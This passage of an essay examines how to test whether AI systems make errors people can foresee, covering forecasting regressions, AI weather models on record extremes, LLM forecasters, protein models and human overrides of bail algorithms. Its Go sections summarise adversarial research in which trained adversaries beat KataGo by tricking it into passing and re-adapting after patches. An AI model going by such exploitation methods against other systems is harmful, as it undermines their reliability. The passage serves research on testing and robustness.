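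For open-ended tasks, such as running a business or planning a city's bus routes, a tester can look for choices that are worse than an available alternative on every plausible goal. If a navigation app's route is slower, longer, more expensive and busier than another it could have chosen, it hardly matters which of these the app was minimizing. To judge other choices, the tester and the system's makers should agree on a score in advance. The result will then show whether people can improve on the system's choices by that score. This is a weaker claim than efficiency under the system's own preferences, but we can check it. Estimates also need an agreed score, because a forecast made to be right on average may differ from one made to avoid embarrassing misses.

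### Whether the system can learn between attempts

Unlike most AI systems, a market tends to change when someone publishes a method for beating it, because traders start using the method and their trades remove the opportunity. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) measured the size of this effect using 97 characteristics of shares that academic studies had found to predict returns. For most of these characteristics, they simulated buying the fifth of shares predicted to do best and short-selling the fifth predicted to do worst.

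The average strategy earned 0.582% a month over the periods that the original studies covered. Its return was 26% lower between the end of those periods and publication, and 58% lower after publication.

The 26% drop came before most traders could have read the research, so McLean and Pontiff treat it as an upper limit on how much of the original pattern was a statistical accident. They attribute the remaining 32 percentage points to traders who learned of the patterns and traded on them. The patterns did not vanish, and they held up better in shares that are costly or risky to trade.

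So the answer to "Can people beat the market with this pattern?" may change after publication, but that doesn't make the earlier answer wrong. Similarly, a frozen AI and one that learns should be judged separately. A trick that beats a frozen program will keep beating it. If the program's makers retrain it and the trick stops working, the old version was still exploitable, and the new version needs its own test.

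The new test has to give the challengers a chance to adapt too. KataGo's developers began including ring positions in its training in December 2022. By May 2023 the original adversary could not win any of 50 games against the latest version, even when that version examined only 32 positions per move. A test that ended there would have missed the remaining weakness. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained the adversary further against a version that never lost to the original, and the adversary's win rate rose from 0% to 92%. This took 8% of the computing power used for the defence.

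A system may look safe if its makers update it last, but weak if challengers can then adapt to it. A tester should say which version she is testing, how much search it may use, whether it can change during the test, and whether challengers may study the final version. The amount of search can matter a lot. An earlier adversary by Wang and colleagues won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, but could not exploit KataGo once the program used 32 or more visits.

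### How many attempts

Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, the strongest program then available on the KGS Go server. Could this have been luck?

Suppose that a person's true chance of winning each game is at most 50%, as the outcome prediction implies if there are no draws, and that the games are independent. Fifteen games have 2^15 = 32,768 possible sequences of wins and losses. One has no losses, and fifteen have exactly one. With a 50% chance per game, all the sequences are equally likely, so the probability of winning 14 or more games is 16/32,768, or about 0.05%. The probability is lower for a weaker player. With a 10% chance per game, which would be generous for a human against a superhuman program, the probability is about one in seven trillion.

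That probability applies only to one person whom the tester picked beforehand. Suppose instead that 1,000 people each play fifteen games, independently, with a 50% chance of winning each game, and we hear only about the best record. The probability that none of them wins 14 or more is (1 − 16/32,768)^1,000, or about 61%, so there is about a 39% chance that at least one person will, even though nobody has found a weakness.

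The simplest remedy is to name the challengers in advance. If that isn't possible, the person with the best record should play fifteen new games. A challenger who was just lucky has at most a 0.05% chance of winning 14 or more again. A tester could also demand a perfect score, which at least one of the 1,000 lucky players would reach only about 3% of the time, but the tester would then miss more real exploits. Even with the 14-win standard, someone with a trick that truly wins 60% of games would pass only about 0.5% of the time, so the tester would need a longer match to detect her.

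The terms also have to fix the number of games. A player with a 50% chance of winning each game has about an 80% chance of being ahead at some point in the first fifteen, so if she may stop whenever she likes, she can usually finish with a winning record. The games also have to be independent. If a program always answers the same moves in the same way, a person who beats it once can win fifteen times by repeating the same game. This shows that the winning moves are repeatable, but it is only one example of a person finding an error.

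Luck does not explain Pelrine's results. Pelrine also beat JBXKata005 after giving it three, five and nine extra stones at the start. A human professional given nine would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since used the attack successfully against KataGo and four other Go programs.

### Judging excuses

After a failed prediction, the written terms tell us which replies deserve a hearing.

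| Excuse | Fair if | Unfair if |
|---|---|---|
| "That case was outside the domain" | The terms excluded it by a description that anyone could have applied beforehand | The terms included it, and the defender redrew the boundary after the loss |
| "The system had a different goal" | Nobody specified the goal, or the system's settings gave it another one | The terms named the goal and the settings matched it |
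| "The challenger used illegitimate tools" | She used a tool, or an amount of computing power, that the terms ruled out | The terms allowed it |
| "The challenger knew something the system didn't" | The terms limited both sides to the same information | The terms allowed private information, or what she knew was the system's own habits |
| "It was luck" | Hers was the best of many records and nobody has repeated it | The tester named her and the number of games in advance, or new games gave the same result |
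| "The makers have fixed it" | The claim was about a system that learns, and new attacks on the fixed version also fail | The claim was about the frozen version |

People made the excuse about goals when an earlier adversary beat KataGo playing without search. The adversary tricked KataGo into passing, which ended the game, while a few of the adversary's stones were still inside KataGo's territory. Human players would normally agree that those stones were dead and that KataGo had won. Under the automatic scoring rules that Wang and colleagues used, the stones kept KataGo from scoring that territory, so it lost. Some people suggested that KataGo was simply following human custom.

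Wang and colleagues could answer by citing KataGo's settings and training. The program receives the scoring rules as an input, it had trained on variants of these rules more than on any others, and its optional features for human-style play were switched off. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games, yet after its last move it always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. It would have had no reason to predict a win if it had knowingly been pursuing some other goal.

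Critics should also be held to terms fixed in advance, because challengers who fail have excuses too. They may say they needed another month, a stronger player or a copy of the program. If the terms promised them a copy and they never got one, the complaint is fair and the test should be rerun. If they got everything the terms promised and still found nothing, the prediction passed that test, and anyone who thinks another month would have made the difference can propose a new test.

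## Testing whether people can foresee errors in forecasts

Forecasts are the easiest estimates to test for foreseeable errors, because we can measure how far off they were once the outcome is known. Economists developed a method for testing one another's forecasts decades ago, and it works equally well on an AI's.

### The regression test

The tester collects many cases in which the system and a person forecast the same quantity before anyone knows the answer. Call the system's forecast f, the person's forecast h and the outcome y. The tester then fits this equation, choosing the a and b that make the squares of the leftover errors u add up to as little as possible:

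y − f = a + b(h − f) + u

The left side is the system's error, which is positive when its forecast was too low. The term h − f is how far the person disagreed with the system. If the system is efficient relative to this person, a and b differ from zero only by chance.

Suppose a is 0 and b is 0.4. When the person's forecast is ten degrees higher than the system's, the outcome will on average be four degrees higher than the system's forecast. Their disagreement therefore predicts the direction of the system's error, and a pooled forecast that gives hers 40% of the weight will be more accurate than the system's forecast alone. If b is 0 and a is 3, her forecasts don't help predict the system's error, but the system's forecasts are three degrees too low on average, which anyone could correct by adding three degrees.

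The procedure combines several older ideas. In 1969, Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz proposed regressing outcomes on the forecasts alone, y = α + βf + u, and checking whether α is 0 and β is 1. If β is less than 1, the forecasts are too extreme and anyone can improve them by shrinking them towards the average. William Nordhaus pointed out in 1987 that an efficient forecaster's revisions should be unpredictable. If an economist has raised her growth forecast three months in a row and we can tell that she will raise it again, she should have raised it further the first time. Econometricians later added the rival forecast h to the regression. If h brings no improvement, they say that f *encompasses* h.

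The tester has to estimate a and b on one set of cases and try the correction on another, because some values of a and b will always improve the forecasts used to choose them, even if the person was guessing. The equation can also miss errors that don't follow a straight line. In the earlier example, where a program's forecasts are three degrees too low in ten coastal towns out of a hundred, the tester might find only that a is about 0.3. To find the coastal error, someone has to suspect it and add a term for coastal towns.

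### How a less accurate person can help

Suppose neither the system's forecasts nor the person's are too high or too low on average. The system's errors have a standard deviation of 2, and the person's have a standard deviation of 3. The system's mean squared error is then 2² = 4 and the person's is 3² = 9, so the person is clearly the worse forecaster.

If their errors are uncorrelated, the best pool gives her a weight of 4/13, or about 31%. Its mean squared error is

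(9/13)² × 4 + (4/13)² × 9 = 36/13

or about 2.8, which is 31% lower than the system's. The system has average superiority over her, but it is far from efficient relative to her.

In practice, the errors of two forecasters who read the same news will be correlated. If the correlation is ρ, her best weight is

b = (4 − 6ρ) / (13 − 12ρ)

| Correlation between their errors | Her best weight | Mean squared error of the pool |
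|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 2.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 3.86 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 4.00 |
| 0.9 | −0.64 | 3.11 |

She adds nothing only if the correlation is exactly 2/3, the ratio of the two standard deviations, as happens when her forecast is the system's forecast plus some random noise of her own. Above 2/3 her weight is negative, because the two share so much of their error that when she is higher than the system, the truth is probably lower than both. The tester should then move the forecast away from hers.

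The table also shows why a test with few cases can easily miss a real weakness. With uncorrelated errors, the tester needs about 20 cases for an 80% chance of detecting that b isn't zero. With a correlation of 0.5, she needs about 210.

### Weather

Meteorologists routinely run regressions like these. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) uses equations from physics to produce an *ensemble*, a set of 50 forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) regressed actual temperatures at each location on the average of this ensemble, adjusting for the season. They fitted the correction on forecasts from 2018 and 2019 and applied it to 2022. Together with a correction to the spread of the forecasts, it improved the overall score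 of three-day-ahead forecasts by 14%. The uncorrected ensemble was therefore inefficient relative to anyone who had two years of its past forecasts and knew some statistics.

AI weather models learn from decades of weather data instead of solving physics equations, and they now beat physics-based models on most average scores. Critics suspected they would do badly on weather more extreme than anything in their training data. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested this by comparing three AI models with HRES, ECMWF's most detailed physics-based forecast. The AI models were GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei, and Fuxi from a team in Shanghai.

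For each place on land and each calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind between 1979 and 2017. They then looked for cases in 2018 and 2020 that broke these records. The year 2020 alone had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though a single heatwave can break records at many neighbouring points.

Over the whole of 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi forecast temperature better than HRES at most ranges. But on the records, HRES beat all three AI models at almost every range, and by the widest margin a few days ahead. The AI models' forecasts were consistently too cool for heat records and too warm for cold records, while HRES erred more evenly in both directions. The AI models' bias grew almost in proportion to the amount by which the weather broke the record.

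People can't foresee this error when the forecast comes out, because its direction depends on knowing that a record fell. For example, say the best possible forecast for a certain kind of day is 38°C, the local record is 40°C, and actual temperatures follow a bell curve around the forecast with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. On days that break the record, the temperature will be about 3 degrees above the forecast on average. On days that reach 42°C or more, it will be about 4.7 degrees above. The forecast is too low on these days, and by more as the margin over the record grows, but nobody can improve it, because adding 3 degrees to every forecast of 38°C would make the forecasts worse overall.

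Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues make this objection in *Beyond the record* (2026) to Zhang's conclusion that the models have a structural problem with unprecedented weather. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi each give a single forecast that is roughly the average of what might happen. Even a perfect forecast of that kind will be too low on days chosen because they turned out very hot.

Zhang and colleagues knew of the problem and ran a fairer check, using only cases where HRES and a version of GraphCast had both *forecast* a record. A forecaster can identify those cases in advance. HRES was still more accurate, so a forecaster could apparently have improved on GraphCast by switching to HRES on those days.

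But the answer for temperature may depend on which estimate of the actual weather testers use, since thermometers don't cover the whole globe. One estimate is ERA5, a reconstruction on which the AI models trained, and another is HRES's own starting conditions. When Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid, the AI models had smaller errors on heat records when measured against ERA5, but HRES had smaller errors when measured against its own starting conditions. This was true even when both models had forecast the record. The case against the AI models was stronger for wind, because HRES was more accurate on observed records by both estimates, but choosing cases by the forecasts could reverse that result too.

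#### Did experts see it coming?

*Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026) quotes two scientists who commented after the results came out. Erich Fischer, a co-author of the study, called them "not unexpected", and Martin Schultz, an outside expert, called them "not too surprising". These remarks are weak evidence that either scientist foresaw the results, because people easily find a result unsurprising once they know it.

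Zhang's team also made a prediction about newer AI models that they had not yet tested. These models give probabilities for a range of outcomes, so they don't have to smooth everything into one average. In their April paper, the team argued that these models would probably have similar trouble with record-breaking weather, since they learn from the same history. The team still suspected this in June and was working on a test, according to Dumé (2026) in *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events*.

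For heat, the evidence so far goes against them. Wessel and colleagues tested two such models, WeatherGen and Google's WeatherNext 2, on weather from 2022. WeatherNext 2 slightly overestimated how often heat records would fall. They happened about 0.97 times as often as its probabilities implied, compared with 1.48 times for the physics-based ensemble. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. The gap was smaller at weather stations, where about half of the records were hotter than every forecast in the AI ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based one.

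The prediction that AI models underestimate extremes had mixed success on the four models that Van Velthoven and colleagues tested. Two days ahead, two of the models, including WeatherNext 2, forecast heat far beyond the old records about two-thirds as often as it occurred, while the other two forecast it more than twice as often as it occurred. These ratios are rough, because only 28 cases were this extreme and some probably came from the same heatwave. Ten days ahead, WeatherNext 2 forecast the most extreme winds five times as often as they occurred. The experts' general argument about training data was reasonable, but it wasn't a reliable guide to the direction of the error.

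#### Storm winds

Tropical cyclones provide better evidence of a foreseeable error. *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2* (2025) describes a 2024 comparison in which AI models followed a storm's path very well but consistently underestimated its winds. Anyone who read that comparison could have predicted that AI forecasts would underestimate the winds of the 2025 storms.

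In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared AI and physics-based forecasts of 41 storms from 2025. The model behind WeatherNext 2 predicted the location better than the physics-based ensemble about 90% of the time. But it underestimated peak winds at short and medium range, as did GenCast, another Google model. The researchers took the strongest wind in each ensemble member before averaging, so the underestimate doesn't come from averaging many possible storms into one.

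Selection could explain part of the result, because the study includes only storms that eventually reached hurricane strength. But the same selection applied to the physics-based ensemble, and its average error stayed below 10%. The most likely cause is the training data. ERA5 understates cyclone winds, and the AI models' wind speeds stayed close to ERA5's even after further training on better data. Zhang and colleagues also mention an experiment in which an AI model's cyclone forecasts improved substantially when its training data included very strong storms.

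To turn this into a clean refutation, a tester would estimate the shortfall from past seasons, add it to the forecasts for every storm next season, including those that stay weak, and see whether the forecasts improve. I expect the correction to help, at least until the models' makers apply it themselves.

### World events

Weather models forecast only the weather, but the large language models behind chatbots can make forecasts on almost any subject, from elections to the Pope's travel plans. Researchers usually compare these models' forecasts with those of *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments.

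In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's ongoing test. If the top system, from the company Cassi AI, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap like the one observed about 41% of the time. Some of the test's questions come from prediction markets, and others are about data series such as share prices. On the data-series questions, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters in a preliminary list.

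Metaculus, a forecasting platform, had found a larger human lead. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) summarizes four quarterly contests between a team of top human forecasters, whom Metaculus calls Pros, and a team of the best AI systems. The Pros finished ahead every time, though in one quarter the gap could have been luck. They still led individual systems in May 2026. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI would overtake the Pros by mid-2027.

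On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Luck probably helps the winner of any one tournament with hundreds of entrants. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI company, compares tournament results to exhibition matches. But luck is a less likely explanation for three AIs in the top five than for one.

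#### Would people still improve the AI's forecasts?

Equal accuracy doesn't make an AI efficient relative to superforecasters. In fact, it almost guarantees the opposite. For any two forecasts f and h and any outcome y,

((f + h)/2 − y)² = ½(f − y)² + ½(h − y)² − ¼(f − h)²

Averaging two forecasts gives a squared error equal to the average of their squared errors minus a quarter of the squared difference between the forecasts. If the AI and the people are equally accurate by this measure over a set of questions, the averaged forecasts will be more accurate than either unless the AI and the people agree on every question.

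Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the AI and the superforecasters both score 0.10 and their forecasts typically differ by 20 percentage points. The average of their forecasts will score 0.10 − ¼ × 0.2² = 0.09, which is better than the AI's score alone. Human forecasts will stop adding anything useful only if the AI is much more accurate than people or knows nearly everything they know.

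Nobody can yet calculate this pool for ForecastBench, because the Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. It compares them with those of today's AI systems by adjusting statistically for how hard the questions were. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, complains in *Not So Fast* that the human predictions stopped two years ago. On the other hand, a reader commenting under the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* objects that the human score is the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one member. The institute plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026, and a tester could then estimate b directly.

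Market prices are a partial substitute. On market questions, ForecastBench gives each entrant the current price, which already pools many people's opinions. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 of 527 entrants scored worse than the price they were given, and that none beat it by more than luck could explain among that many entrants. Anyone could have improved on those 442 entrants' forecasts by copying the price instead. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the price.

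The market price partly reflects AI forecasts, though. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that large numbers of AI users are joining the big prediction markets. Some AI companies say they make money there. FutureSearch, for instance, gained 6% on $100,000 between June and September by betting where its AI disagreed with the market. If such profits last, they will show that an AI can foresee errors in market prices, but people may still be able to foresee some of the AI's errors.

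People can predict some errors of AI forecasters even without a rival forecast. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a simple recalibration of the systems' probabilities improved their Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. The method, Platt scaling, resembles Mincer and Zarnowitz's regression, adapted to probabilities. If such a correction is fitted on old questions and still improves forecasts on new ones, the uncorrected system was inefficient. The same source describes AI systems that mistake an open question for one already settled and give a nearly certain answer. Their builders can foresee that such forecasts will be too extreme, and many now set upper and lower limits on the probabilities.

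People may also be able to foresee which kinds of question an AI will forecast badly. A conditional question asks how one event would change the chance of another, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these questions about a year ago, and that experts still expect superforecasters to beat them. Conditional questions are therefore a promising domain for a test, though the experts would still have to give better probabilities than the AI.

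### Protein structures

Testers of weather and election forecasts have to wait for a case that might expose an error, but chemists can create one. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and *co-folding models* such as AlphaFold 3 predict that shape together with the position of a smaller molecule attached to it. No chemist working by hand could match their accuracy on ordinary proteins. But a chemist can change the protein in a way that ought to have an obvious effect and check whether the prediction changes.

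Masters and colleagues designed tests of this kind for four models in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*. One test used CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Positively charged parts of the protein hold ATP's negatively charged phosphate groups in place. The researchers replaced the amino acids that touch ATP with glycine, which has almost nothing that could hold ATP there. A model that has learned the physics should no longer place ATP as before, but one that has mostly learned which shapes tend to go together might leave it where it was, because the training data contain many proteins with ATP attached. The researchers repeated the test on a second protein, MEK1, whose structure was not in any of the models' training data.

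A larger study of altered proteins, *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, reports the failure a chemist would expect from this reasoning. It started from 200 proteins and changed between 5% and 70% of the amino acids in each. The changes were chosen to be as disruptive as possible, such as replacing a small amino acid that repels water with a large one that attracts it, and were concentrated near the middle of the chain. The study found predicted structures that stayed the same when physics implied they should change, and misleading confidence scores.

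Here people can say before running the model that its predicted structure will be too close to the original. This is weaker evidence than a failed weather forecast if nobody has made the altered protein and measured its shape, because the chemists' expectation could be wrong. That is hard to believe, though, when 70% of the protein's amino acids have been replaced by bad substitutes.

The models do predict the effects of some changes. *Analysing protein complexes in plant science* cites a study in which AlphaFold 3's results had a correlation of 0.86 with laboratory measurements of how mutations alter the strength of binding, but adds that its own tests did not consistently produce results this good. The efficiency claim might hold if it were restricted to natural proteins, but it would then leave out much of what drug designers and protein engineers want the models for.

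### Consistency checks

When nobody knows the right answer or will learn it soon enough to be useful, a tester can still ask the system related questions and check whether its answers are consistent with each other. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed this in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* as a way to test systems whose answers people can't grade.

The researchers found contradictions in all three areas they tried. A chess program gave opposite evaluations to two boards that were equivalent under the rules. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 predicted that sports records would get worse in some years, although a record can only stand or improve. An AI judge refused a defendant bail, then granted it after the researchers added a felony to his criminal record.

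*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures how bad such a contradiction is by treating the system's probabilities as prices and calculating how much profit a trader could guarantee by betting against them. Suppose the system gives a 60% chance that a bill will pass and a 50% chance that it will not, which add up to 110% instead of 100%. A trader could sell the system a bet on each outcome at those prices, with the winning bet paying $1. The trader would collect $1.10 and pay out $1 whatever happens, for a profit of 10 cents.

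In practice, prices move as people trade, so the study uses a standard type of automated market whose operator risks a limited amount. For a pair of opposite events with probabilities p and q, the guaranteed profit is

V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

With p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, V is about 0.0102. In the study, any value of 0.01 or more is a failure, so this pair only just fails.

The contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. If the bill's true chance of passing was 50%, the first answer was too high. If it was 60%, the second was too high, and if it was 80%, the first was too low. KataGo's confidence that it would win games it was about to lose was more informative, because that estimate was plainly too high.

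Even so, a person can sometimes use a contradiction to improve the answers. A 50% chance of failure implies a 50% chance of passing, so the system has in effect given two estimates that the bill will pass, 60% and 50%. By the same equation that showed the benefit of pooling, replacing both with their average, 55%, reduces their combined squared error whatever happens to the bill. The gain is only 0.005 here, and someone who needed only one of the two answers might end up with a worse one. But a person can announce the rule "ask both ways and average" in advance, and across many contradictory pairs it must lower the total error. If the system could easily have made the same check itself and didn't, it has left room for someone else to improve its answers.

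Passing the checks is much weaker evidence. A forecaster that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question will never contradict itself about whether a bill will pass or fail, but anyone who knows that bills rarely pass can beat it.

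## Testing whether human overrides improve on a system

People who work with an AI rarely record their own forecasts for a tester to compare with the system's. They look at its output and either accept it or override it with their own answer. Hospitals and courts often require this because they expect a person to catch some of the system's mistakes. But if the system is efficient relative to these people, and both have the same information, their overrides won't improve its results on average.

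Researchers can test this prediction by showing people the system's output, letting them change it, and comparing the final decisions with those the system alone would have made in the same cases. Comparing them with the decisions of unaided people would instead measure whether the system helps people. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 60% of cases correctly by herself, an AI diagnoses 80% correctly, and the doctor gets 75% right when she can see the AI's answer and change it. The AI helps the doctor, but her changes lower accuracy from 80% to 75%.

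### Why good information can produce bad overrides

An override has to be roughly the right size as well as in the right direction. Let f be the system's estimate, δ the amount by which a person changes it, and y the outcome. Over many cases, her changes alter the mean squared error by

(1 − 2b) × the mean of δ²

where b is the mean of δ(y − f) divided by the mean of δ². As in the regression test for forecasts, b is the weight that her disagreement with the system deserves.

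Her overrides improve the estimates only if b is greater than ½, but the system is inefficient relative to her if b is reliably above zero. For example, suppose a program values houses and an estate agent moves each valuation up or down by $20,000. On average, the sale price differs from the program's figure by $5,000 in the direction she chose, so b is 0.25. Her overrides make the valuations worse, but moving each valuation by a quarter of her change would improve on the program.

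So if both sides have the same information, a reliable gain from overrides refutes the efficiency claim, but a loss doesn't confirm it.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

Psychologists were comparing experts with formulas long before people could override AI systems. In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the American psychologist Paul Meehl distinguished two ways of making predictions from data about a person. In clinical prediction, an expert studies the data and forms a judgement, while in statistical prediction, a formula combines the data, often by adding up points. Researchers had used both methods to predict outcomes such as students' grades and whether prisoners would break parole.

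Meehl had few comparisons to review, and most favoured the formulas or showed no clear difference. Later studies gave similar results. His 1996 preface, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, reports that no more than 5% of 136 studies favoured the clinicians. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

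These results mostly concern whether formulas do better than clinicians on average, so they leave open whether a clinician who saw the formula's answer could correct some of its errors. Meehl's book quotes the psychologist Gordon Allport's objection to relying on formulas. Allport argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent from a broken home doesn't necessarily have an 80% chance of reoffending, because the statistics may leave out something about him.

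Meehl's example of such a fact is known as the *broken-leg case*. A formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that he has just broken his leg. The formula does not account for broken legs, probably because they are too rare to show up in its data, so we should override it.

This override succeeds because we have information that the formula doesn't use, so it doesn't refute a claim of efficiency that assumes equal information. But it does show that even if a system is efficient given its inputs, we shouldn't follow it automatically when we have other relevant information.

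Human overrides can make predictions worse, because people often mistake irrelevant facts for broken legs. Suppose that over 100 nights the professor has a broken leg on two, and the formula gets both wrong. On the other 98 nights it is right 85% of the time. A colleague reverses its prediction on the two broken-leg nights and on ten others, when she has heard that he is tired or busy, which has no bearing on whether he goes. On those ten nights she corrects 1.5 errors on average and introduces 8.5 new ones. She also corrects both broken-leg errors, so overall she makes five more mistakes than the formula.

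### Experiments with people and AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, an AI did alone, and the two did together. In over 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so most of these experiments test overrides.

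The experiments used different scores, so the researchers converted each difference into standard deviations, a measure called Hedges' g. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. (This baseline is slightly too hard to beat, because picking the better of two measured scores favours whichever was lucky.)

The average covers two opposite results. The combination of people and AI did worse than the AI by 0.54 where the AI alone was better than the people, but it did better than the people by 0.46 where the people alone were better.

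One of the experiments shows both patterns with the same interface and an equally accurate AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also judge better when to trust themselves. People's tendency to favour their own opinions may also matter, since it does less harm when those opinions are better than the AI's.

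The bird result shows that people could improve on that AI, but the AI had already failed the outcome prediction by doing worse than people did. The efficiency claim is more interesting for tasks where the AI does better than people, and on those tasks overrides made the results worse on average.

More recent experiments with generative AI show the same pattern. In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reported results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in their earlier review. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments never measured the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the data may contain undetected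 errors.

In the 2026 data, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. The earlier review found only three experiments with a division of labour fixed in advance, too few to tell whether it helped.

Both meta-analyses average over experiments in which people knew more than the AI and experiments in which they didn't. Finding out why overrides fail requires studies that recorded what each side knew.

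### Judges who override a risk score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges who decided whether to release defendants before trial in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. An algorithm gave each defendant a risk score based on facts such as age and criminal record, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

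A judge might override the algorithm only because she is more lenient than its designers, which wouldn't make her a worse predictor. To separate skill from leniency, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. The better predictor is the one whose released defendants less often miss a court date or get arrested again, which the researchers call misconduct.

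#### Outcomes that nobody observes

The algorithm would have released some defendants whom the judge detained, and nobody knows how those defendants would have behaved. A tester could assume first that all of them would have misbehaved and then that none would have, but this only shows that the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm is between 0% and 98%, a range too wide to be useful.

The researchers got a better answer from the way the court assigns cases. Defendants arrested at the same place and time are assigned to judges almost at random, so different judges see similar defendants. The researchers took all the defendants below some risk score and calculated the share each judge released and how many of those released misbehaved. They plotted one against the other, fitted a straight line to the judges' points, and extended it to where a judge would release everyone below that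 score. The height of the line there estimates the misconduct rate under the algorithm, because the algorithm would release everyone below a cutoff. They repeated this for a range of cutoffs.

By this method, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Overrides raised the misconduct rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69% of judges (standard error 14 points) did worse than they would have by choosing defendants at random. The misconduct rate was 15.9% among the defendants whom judges released, but the estimate for all defendants is 14.7%, so it seems the court could have lowered the rate by releasing everybody.

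The main result doesn't depend much on how far the line extends. Some judges release nearly everyone with a low score, so little extrapolation is needed. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed extreme outcomes for the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

The law allowed the judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, but they might also have had a different goal, such as preventing violent crime even if more defendants missed court dates. When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse.

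#### An inefficient algorithm that most judges made worse

The same study shows that the algorithm made avoidable errors, which counts against concluding that it was efficient relative to most of the judges. Most judges had the chance to correct these errors but added more of their own. The researchers built a more flexible statistical model from the same inputs, and it lowered misconduct by a further 0.4 percentage points on average. A statistician with a computer could therefore improve on the algorithm without any new information.

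The better judges seem to have succeeded by using information that the algorithm ignored. Every judge received a report that included facts outside the risk score, such as whether the defendant was homeless and details of the alleged offence. Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into a group likely to be worse than the algorithm and a group with a better chance of beating it. They modelled each group's decisions using only the algorithm's inputs. The two models did about equally well, and both did slightly worse than the algorithm. But the better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. These results suggest that the groups differed mainly in how they used the extra facts, although luck explains part of the difference because the researchers sorted the judges by their results.

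The weaker judges also reacted to events that gave them almost no useful information. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts, even though the defendants in those shifts had no connection with the crime. The better judges' release rate barely changed after such cases.

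### Radiologists with and without patient histories

The judges' study gave only indirect evidence of how people used their extra information. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) controlled the information directly. They asked 227 professional radiologists to estimate the probability that patients had certain chest conditions. The radiologists saw either an X-ray alone or an X-ray with an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both.

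The AI, CheXpert, dates from 2019 and uses only the X-ray. The researchers defined the correct answers as the averaged opinion of five experienced chest radiologists who had seen both the X-ray and the patient's history.

| Information added | Average effect on radiologists |
|---|---|
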